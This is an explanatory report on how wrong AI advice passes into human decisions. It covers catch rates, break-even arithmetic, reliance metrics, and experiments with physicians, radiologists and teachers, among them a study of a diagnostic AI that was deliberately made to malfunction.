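# When AI advice is often wrong: how errors enter joint decisions, and how interfaces try to calibrate trust

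## How an AI error becomes a joint error

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system (the AI adviser) recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, a doctor reads a scan alongside a program's suggested diagnosis, or a voter asks a chatbot when the registration deadline falls. The person can follow the advice or reject it, and a common reason for keeping a person involved is that people can correct the machine's mistakes. People sometimes do correct them, and how harmful a frequently wrong adviser is depends on how often they do.

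Researchers distinguish trust, which is roughly the belief that an adviser will help when the outcome is uncertain, from reliance, which is whether a person follows the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still judges the adviser's recommendation to be the best option available. A person can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular piece of advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, add that time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence can all change reliance, so trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

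Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. One route to overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence. Trust calibration is the effort to match trust and reliance to how reliable the adviser actually is, overall and case by case. (Confidence calibration is a different property, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.)

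Schemmer and colleagues point out that deciding case by case whether to follow an adviser helps only when a person can detect some pattern in its errors. Otherwise, the best policy is to always follow the adviser if it is better than you on average and never follow it if it is worse.

The rest of this report mainly uses two quantities. The catch rate is how often the final decision is right when the AI output is wrong. The unassisted baseline is how accurate the same people are on the same cases without the AI.

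### How often the adviser is wrong

The strongest models of late 2026 rarely err on many tasks, but voting logistics is an exception. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI platforms, using questions voters commonly type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that 13.9% of the October answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and that 5.9% could have led a voter to, for example, miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and OpenAI's ChatGPT in one in ten. Anthropic objected that part of the test ran through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have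 been inactive, and the nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the web version (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

Other counts from the same autumn are much higher, though some of the difference comes from how they define an error. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026) classed 29% of answers to generic English-language questions as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of those were only incomplete or unclear, and excluding them leaves 12% of all answers, close to Gardner's figure. Two of the answers, both from Meta's Muse Spark, put Election Day on November 4, a day late. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reported the highest number, from a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which chatbots got basic information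 wrong at rates of up to 48%.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions from many academic disciplines. That leaves about a quarter of the answers wrong. This is not an error rate for everyday use, since the exam's makers chose the questions for their difficulty. But people most want advice on hard questions, where they are also least able to check it.

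### The arithmetic

Suppose the AI is right on a share *a* of cases. Let *q1* be the person's final accuracy when the AI is right, and *q0* the person's final accuracy when the AI is wrong, which is the catch rate. Every case belongs to one group or the other, so:

joint accuracy = *a*·*q1* + (1 − *a*)·*q0*

A person who accepts everything has a *q1* of 100% and a *q0* of zero, and joint accuracy is simply the AI's accuracy. A person who ignores the advice performs at the unassisted baseline, *h*. Most people land somewhere in between. Advice does harm when joint accuracy drops below *h*, and setting the two equal gives the AI accuracy at which that happens:

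break-even *a* = (*h* − *q0*) / (*q1* − *q0*)

In an invented example, a person working alone gets 75% of cases right, both where the AI is right and where it is wrong. Right advice raises the person's accuracy to 92%, while wrong advice lowers it to 45%.

| AI accuracy | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 89.7% |
| 90% | 75% | 87.3% |
| 70% | 75% | 77.9% |
| 64% (break-even) | 75% | about 75% |
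| 50% | 75% | 68.5% |

Right advice raises this person's accuracy by 17 points and wrong advice lowers it by 30. The person therefore breaks even when the AI is right 64% of the time, or almost 1.8 times for every time it is wrong. The gap between *q1* and *q0*, here 47 points, determines how much of the AI's error reaches the final decisions. Each one-point drop in the AI's accuracy lowers the accuracy of the final decisions by almost half a point.

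At 90%, the pair does worse than the AI would alone. Between roughly 64% and 85%, it does better than either member would alone, which researchers call complementarity.

It is a simplification to assume that people working alone are equally accurate on the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. If the AI's errors fall mostly on cases that people also find hard, wrong advice can overturn fewer correct decisions. The break-even point is then *L* / (*L* + *G*), where *L* is the loss that advice causes on cases where the AI is wrong and *G* is the gain it brings on cases where the AI is right.

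A catch rate of 45% is realistic, if anything slightly high. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants who saw advice without explanations overrode it in 40.0% of the trials where it was wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately falsified some of the ratings. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. The 44% counts disagreement with the output, which is a weaker standard than a correct final decision, and the experts often recognised a bad output without changing their own ratings.

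*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* repeats an estimate by Wickens and Dixon that an aid with a reliability below about 70–75% may be worse than no aid. Any such number needs care, because under the formula the break-even point depends on how accurate people are without the aid. The same adviser can therefore help beginners and harm specialists. With *q1* and *q0* as in the illustration, raising the unassisted baseline to 80% moves the break-even point above 74%. If the baseline is 60%, an adviser that is right only a third of the time still helps.

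### Why the two rates move

The table assumes that *q1* and *q0* stay fixed as the AI gets better or worse. This assumption is convenient but probably false, for several reasons that do not all affect the values in the same direction.

People rely on an adviser more or less depending on how well it performs. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and others in which people quickly came to over-rely on a high-performing system and under-relied on a poor one. In the formula, a better AI raises *q1* and lowers *q0*, and a worse one does the opposite. Some of this adjustment is sensible, since people who have learned that an adviser is usually wrong should check it more. But it also makes a catch rate measured with one model a poor guide to the catch rate with a better or worse one.

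People may be more likely to miss an AI error when such errors are rare. Psychologists have long known of a prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets appear less often. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same effect among people labelling data. In one experiment, when only 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them. Adding more judges did not help in that condition, because when each person misses more than half the targets, a majority vote tends to miss them too. These people were not weighing AI advice, so applying the result to AI errors is an inference, but a reviewer looking for the one wrong recommendation in twenty is doing a rather similar job.

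Greater task difficulty can make people rely on an AI more or less. When a task gets harder, the AI errs more, but the person also feels less able to manage alone. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes both possibilities. People may keep relying on the aid even where they could judge better without it, which Wickens and Dixon compare to clinging to a concrete life preserver. Or they may notice its mistakes accumulating and stop using it.

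How people respond to an AI error seems to depend partly on the size of the error and the difficulty of the task. The experts in *EduPanel* flagged 29% of planted errors when the false rating was two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four, so if a model's remaining errors are subtle, people will catch a smaller share of them. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate after it failed at an easy task than after it failed at a hard one. This is a reasonable way to judge a human colleague, but it can mislead people about an AI system, which may get an easy item wrong and a similar but harder one right.

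AI advice does the most harm when the case is hard and the wrong answer is plausible. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which the AI had low confidence, the kind for which a system would ask for human help. The AI was right on only 46 of them (38%). One form of assistance showed participants the model's outputs directly. It raised their accuracy well above the baseline on those 46 items but brought no meaningful gain on the other 76, where participants adopted the AI's wrong answer more often than not.

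### Measuring reliance from three answers

To know whether advice changed a decision, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided without it. Usually, the participant answers alone, sees the advice, and then answers again. The initial answer, the advice, and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes how different schools of research label these combinations. The table shows the two most common schemes.

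| Initial answer | Advice | Final answer | Label from advice and outcome alone | Label of Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | not counted |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not counted |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | incorrect self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct AI reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | incorrect AI reliance |
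| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | not counted |
| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four rows in which the advice merely confirms the person's first answer, since nobody can tell there whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. From the other four they build two ratios:

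- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person starts wrong and receives right advice, the share in which the person switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person starts right and receives wrong advice, the share in which the person holds on to the right answer.

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a person who scored 1 on both would sort good advice from bad perfectly. In a task with two possible answers, assuming people almost never abandon an answer the AI has confirmed, the formula's *q0* is about *h* × RSR and its *q1* is about *h* + (1 − *h*) × RAIR. The illustration above, with its 75% baseline, corresponds to an RSR of 60% and a RAIR of 68%.

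The conversion matters because RSR alone can overstate how often people catch wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people each judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The program giving advice was 86% accurate on such reviews in general, but the researchers picked the 16 so that half of the advice was wrong. Among the 100 participants who saw advice without explanations, RSR was 72% and RAIR only 30%. But RSR counts only cases where people were right before seeing the advice, and these participants were right just 55.5% of the time at that stage. If they were initially as accurate on the reviews with wrong advice as on those with correct advice, they caught about 40% of all the wrong advice. Their accuracy after advice was 53.9%, so the advice left them no better off, and perhaps slightly worse.

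The method's inventors concede that answering before seeing the advice changes the task. A person who has committed to an answer may anchor on it, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this explains the low RAIR in their own data. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to study people who see the case and the advice together, because many real decisions include no independent first answer. Most of the evidence still comes from experiments that asked for an answer first, as did 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Twenty of the 22 also used lay participants, who may rely on advice quite differently from professionals working in their own field.

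*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) raises a deeper objection, that both schemes in the table judge reliance by hindsight. Someone who follows a 90% accurate adviser, with no sign that today's advice is bad, will follow it into error one time in ten. Both schemes count each of those errors as overreliance, even though the choice was sound. The paper instead defines reliance as the probability that a person sides with the AI when the two disagree, and compares it with the probability for an ideally rational person who has the same information. Overreliance then means siding with the AI too often overall. Failing to tell when to side with the AI is a separate fault, which the paper calls discrimination loss. The framework measures each fault by how much it reduces performance.

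A wrong final answer does not prove that the decision behind it was foolish. The distinction matters in practice because a person who sides with the AI too often may only need to know its true accuracy, whereas someone who sides with it on the wrong cases needs help judging the cases themselves. But the catch rate shows how many of the AI's errors get through, and those errors can harm patients even when the doctor's decision was rational.

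### What an average can hide

Accuracy is the most common measure in this field, reported in 16 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, but accuracy alone doesn't measure how often people reject wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical AI that is right 70% of the time and two changes to its interface, each of which brings final accuracy to 60%. With the first interface, people follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct, and reject every wrong one, for a catch rate of 100%. With the second, they follow 90%, including every wrong one, so the catch rate is zero.

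Average joint accuracy can rise even as the catch rate falls. When the person from the earlier illustration works with an AI that is right 80% of the time, they catch 45% of its errors and joint accuracy is 82.6%. If a new model is right 95% of the time, and the person, seeing so few errors, relaxes until the catch rate falls to 20%, joint accuracy rises to 88.4% and the upgrade looks like a success by that measure. But if the system then meets a kind of case that it gets right only half the time, joint accuracy is 56% until the person notices, compared with 68.5% at the old catch rate.

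This would be hard to predict from an ordinary audit. In a sample of 100 decisions made with the better model, about five involve wrong advice, which is too few to estimate a catch rate. Researchers get around this by planting errors, as *EduPanel* did, or by choosing cases where the AI is wrong far more often than usual. With either method, participants may behave differently from people who encounter an error once a week.

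Asking people how much they trust the system is easier but less informative. Schemmer and colleagues found that participants with higher trust had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, so more trust can improve or worsen decisions, depending on how often the adviser is right. Trust ratings can also fail to follow changes in the adviser's reliability. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants worked with automation whose reliability changed from one block of trials to the next, and received immediate feedback on their performance. Their performance followed these changes, but their trust ratings did not. Initial reliability affected the ratings, which then drifted down in both groups.

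## Physicians given wrong AI advice

Most reliance experiments use lay volunteers. Physicians' years of training might help them catch more of an AI's errors. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review from 2026, found 13 studies that reported results separately for correct and incorrect advice. Incorrect advice often lowered diagnostic performance, although experts and more self-confident people followed it less readily. It is harder to tell whether the doctors would have done better without advice, because several of the experiments never measured their unaided performance.

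### An AI that is usually right

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answer and cited sources of CORA, a language-model system, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues call this ratio relative self-reliance.

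That ratio leaves out the questions on which the physician and CORA were both wrong. The study's counts allow a calculation that includes them:

| | Decisions | Physicians alone | Physicians with CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 73.4% | 89.6% |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 52.2% | 33.7% |
| All | 736 | 70.8% | 82.6% |

CORA was wrong on one decision in eight, and physicians caught 34% of these errors. In every case they caught, the physician had started with the right answer and kept it. On the 44 decisions where both CORA and the physician were wrong at the start, no physician reached the right answer.

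CORA's errors also fell on questions that the physicians found hard. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 18 points on those questions, and right advice raised it by about 16 points on the others, so CORA had to be right roughly 53% of the time for the physicians to break even. It was right 87.5% of the time, so they gained a lot overall despite missing most of its errors, although they would have gained more by copying every answer.

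The cited sources seem to have influenced whether physicians accepted CORA's wrong answers. When physicians judged that none of the citations supported the wrong answer, they kept the right one in 23 of 25 cases. When they judged that at least one did, they kept the right answer in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so those already leaning towards CORA's answer may have been more likely to see support for it.

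### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested radiologists with an adviser that was wrong more often. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and placed each in a category of BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed an AI system was suggesting the category, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which made the supposed system seem reliable. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

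The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly. The last column is the average of the two rates, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions.

| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Overall, with 70% of suggestions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% |

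Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to reach the correct rating, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong. Accurate AI advice would therefore hide most of the difference between novices and experts. If the suggestions were right 95% of the time, and each group's accuracy with right and wrong suggestions stayed the same, the overall gap between the most and least experienced groups would shrink from almost 10 percentage points to 4.

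Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a breast was. On the study's measure of bias, they scored 4.0 for such suggestions, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

A serious gap in the study is that nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. Radiologists did much worse with wrong suggestions than with right ones, but some of that difference could exist without any advice if the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions happened to be harder. The study also doesn't show whether the suggestions did harm overall. They would have hurt an inexperienced radiologist who could rate more than 62% of the mammograms correctly alone, and helped one who would have scored lower.

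Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises two more problems with the experiment. The readings had no consequences for patients, and the AI's error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. Sánchez concludes that the experiment proves radiologists are susceptible to wrong AI advice but doesn't show how large the effect is in routine screening. That seems right, but the high error rate doesn't necessarily exaggerate the problem, because the prevalence effect might lead radiologists to catch a smaller share of the AI's errors in a real clinic, where errors are rarer.

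Later studies did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms with and without an AI system. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable when working alone and only 7 of 30 with the AI. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. This suggests that the false alarms did not sway the most experienced group, though the set of scans was small.

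Missed disease may be a more dangerous kind of error. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted 60 screening cases, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The team had filled the set with cases that the tool got wrong. On the cancers the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images.

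False alarms had the opposite effect. On normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity, the share they correctly left alone, rose from 21% to 39%. These cases were evidently hard for people as well, and the tool gave each mark a score, so a low score may have reassured them. Practice may also have helped, since the readings with AI always came second. But a missed cancer could also be worse than a false mark because it gives the reader no particular spot to check, while a false mark directs the reader to a spot where they can look and disagree.

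### Errors planted in half the cases

Radiologists judge an image in seconds, whereas a general diagnosis involves more reasoning, and the doctor can often choose whether to consult an AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and critically evaluating their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

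Half the physicians received the six recommendations unaltered, and the other half received them with errors that the researchers had planted in three. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's public record, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify.

The main result is a score for reasoning, not the share of diagnoses that were right. The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the marking scheme. For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses and listed the findings for and against each. They then chose a top diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Each plausible diagnosis earned one point, and the other items earned one point for a partly correct answer and two for a fully correct one. If markers graded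 the findings separately for each diagnosis, a perfect answer would earn 23 points, only two of them for the top diagnosis. A physician could therefore accept a planted error and still score fairly well. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group had written them.

The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. The raw difference is 11.6 points, but the trial reports 14.0 because it uses a statistical model to adjust for other differences between the groups. With only 22 physicians in each group, one group could easily have stronger doctors by chance. Adjustment also widened the gap in scores for the top diagnosis, from 14.4 points to 18.3, which suggests that the group given errors had a slight advantage in other respects. The choice between the two overall figures matters little, since the 95% confidence interval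 for the adjusted difference (8.3 to 19.7 points) includes the raw difference.

Both figures average over six cases, only three of which contained errors, so they understate the effect of a planted error on a single case. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the difference on the other three would be about 23 points raw or 28 adjusted.

Only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. If the errors affected only those physicians, their loss was even larger, between 33 and 40 points on a flawed case. This is a rough estimate, since a physician may have consulted the model on some cases and ignored it on others.

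As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group. It shows that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune, but the effect might have been worse without the training. (The team has since tried adding accuracy cues to the advice, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.)

The trial also had no group without AI. In the same team's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians scored 42.6% with conventional resources alone and 71.4% when they could also use a language model. Physicians whose advice was wrong half the time scored higher than both groups, at 73.3%, but the two trials had different participants and may have used different cases, so comparing them can't settle whether the flawed advice was better than none.

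### Whether it matters that the advice comes from a machine

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected to Qazi and colleagues' conclusion. They argued that the trial measured the effect of misinformation, and that any misinformation would have had the same effect. Both groups had access to the same model and differed only in that one received false statements. Doctors in that group made worse diagnoses. Automation bias means deferring to machines, but the trial had no condition in which the same false statements came from a colleague or a textbook.

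Researchers could settle the matter by giving doctors identical wrong advice and telling a random half that it came from an AI and the other half that it came from a person. If the AI label makes doctors accept more errors, they are deferring to the machine, and if it makes no difference, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already run a similar experiment with chest X-rays. In it, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each diagnosed eight cases, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but it was labeled as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist. In both groups, diagnostic accuracy was higher with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, by around 40%. The label did not significantly affect accuracy in either group.

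The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as much, which shows why trust and reliance should be measured separately. Individuals also varied widely. Among the radiologists, 28% got every case with inaccurate advice wrong and 28% got every one right. Among the other physicians, 42% got every such case wrong and 17% got every one right. Each person saw only two of these cases, so some of this variation is luck.

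This evidence favours the objection, but it doesn't show that the label never matters. In a follow-up with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, participants saw only correct advice, and their diagnoses were more accurate when it was labelled as coming from AI. If the label makes physicians more likely to accept correct advice, it could presumably make them more likely to accept wrong advice too.

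A much larger experiment outside medicine found exactly that, though only for one kind of error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a provisional mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, and others saw work that deserved a 2. A list beside the exercise stated which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. When the provisional mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were about 1.4 points from the fair one if they were told a colleague had given it, and about 1.6 if they were told an AI had. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the error was 22% larger under the AI label. When the provisional mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

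The teachers, like the radiologists, had a lower opinion of the AI than of the human. Perhaps they accepted its harsh marks because people expect machines to be strict. Teachers who believed a colleague had given the mark missed by 1.4 points on a ten-point scale, and those who believed the AI had given it missed by 0.3 points more, so most of the harm came from the advice being wrong rather than from its supposed source.

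How to prevent a wrong diagnosis depends on whether it began with deference to a machine or with ordinary suggestibility, though the result is the same for the patient. If doctors treat wrong advice from an AI much as they treat wrong advice from a colleague, teaching them to distrust AI in particular may not help much. Gaube and colleagues observe that the timing of the advice also differs, since physicians usually ask a colleague after they have looked at the case themselves, whereas an automated system can present advice before they have formed an opinion.

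### A heart-sound classifier that stops working

All the advisers discussed so far had a roughly constant error rate. A deployed system can get worse, for example after a technical fault or when it is used on patients unlike those in its training data, and hospitals often rely on the physician to notice. In an experiment reported in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), radiographers and students worked with a model that had done well on laboratory images but was right on only 12 of 21 clinical X-ray examinations. Its feedback helped them in most conditions, but not when the feedback was wrong.

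Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians notice when a diagnostic AI malfunctions. They call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 (37.5%) were final-year medical students, 19 were residents, who still work under supervision, and 11 were more experienced. On average, participants rated their own skill at listening to hearts as 3 out of 5. The study found no effect of experience, but with so few senior doctors it could easily have missed one.

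Participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds through headphones, saw two visualisations of each on screen, and classified each as normal or abnormal. An AI system recommended one of the two answers. The researchers told participants beforehand that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, correctly identifying 97% of abnormal hearts and 89% of normal ones. In fact, the researchers had set the recommendations by hand so that the system was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. Half the recordings in each block of ten were abnormal, and a pilot study had helped to make the blocks about equally difficult.

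Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording themselves, saw the recommendation, and could then revise their answer. Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can accept advice. It also gave the researchers a baseline for how those 24 people performed without advice.

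| Block | AI accuracy | AI errors in ten recordings | Participants' final accuracy | Better than the AI alone? | At least as good as people alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81.5% | no | yes |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 miss | above 60%, below baseline | yes | no |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 misses | above 50%, below baseline | yes | no |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 misses | 58.3% | yes | no |

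People's unassisted performance did not change significantly from block to block. With the AI, their performance fell below that level as soon as the AI's accuracy dropped to 60%, and it stayed below.

The last block is the easiest to interpret because there are only two possible answers and the AI always gave the wrong one. Every wrong final answer therefore agreed with the AI, and the accuracy of 58.3% is also the catch rate. Participants gave 480 final answers in this block, and 200 were wrong. Those 200 errors can't all be attributed to the AI, because people misclassify some heart sounds without help, and those mistakes would also match the AI's answer. The harm done by the advice is the difference between 58.3% and the baseline accuracy.

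A person who knew that a system was always wrong about a yes-or-no question could get every answer right by choosing the opposite, but no participant came close to doing this. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without being asked that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about the system had changed, 18 said that its reliability had fallen.

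### Why so few noticed

The trials never revealed the correct diagnosis, so participants could not count the AI's mistakes. The only sign of trouble in the advice itself was that they disagreed with it more and more. The strength of that signal depends on how accurate they were alone. The invented person from the break-even example is right 75% of the time without help. If that person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, the person should expect to disagree with a 96% accurate AI on between two and three recordings in ten. The person would actually disagree on 3 in ten in the first block, 4.5 in the second, 5 in the third and 7.5 in the last.

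Someone keeping a tally would probably have become suspicious by the third block. But a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong, and participants at first had good reason to think the mistake was theirs. If the AI is 96% accurate and the person 75%, the AI is right in 89% of their disagreements. Deferring to it is then sensible, and Guo and colleagues had this kind of case in mind when they objected to judging reliance by hindsight. By the second block, the AI would be right in only a third of the disagreements. Deferring would then be a bad policy, but nothing on the screen would indicate the change.

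The ratings fit this explanation. Trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, even though the system had gone from nearly always right to always wrong. Confidence also fell, from 3.39 to 3.04. Participants who answered first became less confident in their initial classifications, although these were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to question their own judgment before they questioned the AI.

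They also say that confidence fell faster than trust, because the drop in initial confidence was significant by the third block, while the drop in trust became significant only in the fourth. But final confidence and trust fell by almost the same number of points. They call this part of their analysis exploratory, and the idea that one decline caused the other remains a guess.

Physicians' opinions about a system may have little influence on what they do with it. In an experiment reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug to be more effective for them. Their attitude to AI and their view of its reliability made no difference. The study suggests that errors also stay hidden because wrong advice can affect the evidence a doctor goes on to collect.

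### Answering first did not help

Schlicker and colleagues predicted that participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation would override more of its errors. Overall, these participants were as accurate as those who saw the recommendation first. In the last block, the participants who answered first did worse, with 52.1% of their final answers correct against 64.6% for the other group. Since every recommendation in that block was wrong, they must have abandoned correct answers they had already given.

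One possible reason is that answering first makes each disagreement explicit. A person who answers "normal" and then reads "abnormal" on seven of ten recordings seems to be corrected repeatedly by a system with a stated accuracy of 96%. Someone who sees the recommendation first may never form a separate opinion to doubt. This would explain the fall in initial confidence, but the experiment did not test it. The difference could also be partly due to chance, since each group had 24 people and the block had ten recordings. Earlier work on other tasks had found that steps like answering first can reduce overreliance.

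The result counts against the simple idea that doctors miss AI errors because they haven't thought about the case. These participants had listened to the heart, chosen an answer and rated their confidence before the AI could influence their judgment of that recording.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

The blocks always came in the same order, which complicates the results because participants were more tired, and more practised, by the time the AI failed. The stable baseline addresses this concern fairly well, because tiredness should have lowered unassisted accuracy too. The evidence is weaker for the group that saw the recommendation first, which had no baseline of its own.

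In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the visualisations of a different recording. They intended this as an extra clue that the system had malfunctioned, which makes the failure to notice more striking. But it also means we can't tell how much of that block's result came from the wrong recommendations and how much from the mismatch. In the second and third blocks, which had no mismatch, performance declined and participants also did worse than they would have done alone.

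The advertised accuracy of 96% is harder to assess. It was false for this system from the first block onwards, and anyone who believed it would have been slow to blame the AI. Participants might well have resisted the advice more if they had been given a lower figure or none. But the researchers took their figures from a published study of AI for heart sounds, and hospitals do buy systems based on validation results, so a doctor whose system breaks down will usually have heard a similar claim about it.

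Real breakdowns would also look different. This one fell from 90% to zero within 40 recordings, so it should have been easy to spot. A slower or partial decline would be harder to detect, and doctors in a clinic have less time. But they can also examine the patient, order another test and find out later what was wrong, which the laboratory participants could not do.

### Two standards for human oversight

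Schlicker and colleagues propose two definitions of successful oversight. The first requires the person and the AI together to do better than the AI alone, and the second requires them to do no worse than the person alone. Complementarity, in which the two together do better than either alone, would satisfy both.

No block met both standards. When the AI was 90% accurate, participants using its advice were 81.5% accurate, which was worse than the AI alone. Some of their errors may have come from accepting its one wrong recommendation, but they must also have rejected at least 41, and perhaps as many as 89, of the 432 right recommendations they received in this block. In the other three blocks, participants did better than the AI alone but worse than they would have done without it.

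Complementarity might still have appeared at an accuracy between 60% and 90%, a range the study did not test. Other studies have also found that people using a good AI scored lower than the AI did alone. The physicians who worked with CORA scored 82.6%, while CORA alone was right on 87.5% of the same decisions. In the earlier trial by the team in Pakistan, the language model alone outscored the physicians who used it by 11.5 points. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while physicians with access to it scored 76%.

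Each standard can be too easy to meet, depending on how accurate the AI is. Almost anyone can improve on an AI that is always wrong, and participants did so in the last block while still letting 42% of its errors through. It is also easy to match an unassisted person with help from an AI that is nearly always right. A hospital therefore has to decide what role it wants the doctor to play. If the doctor is there to catch malfunctions, the relevant measure is how the doctor performs when the AI fails. A result below the unassisted baseline means that the patient would have been safer without the AI in those cases.

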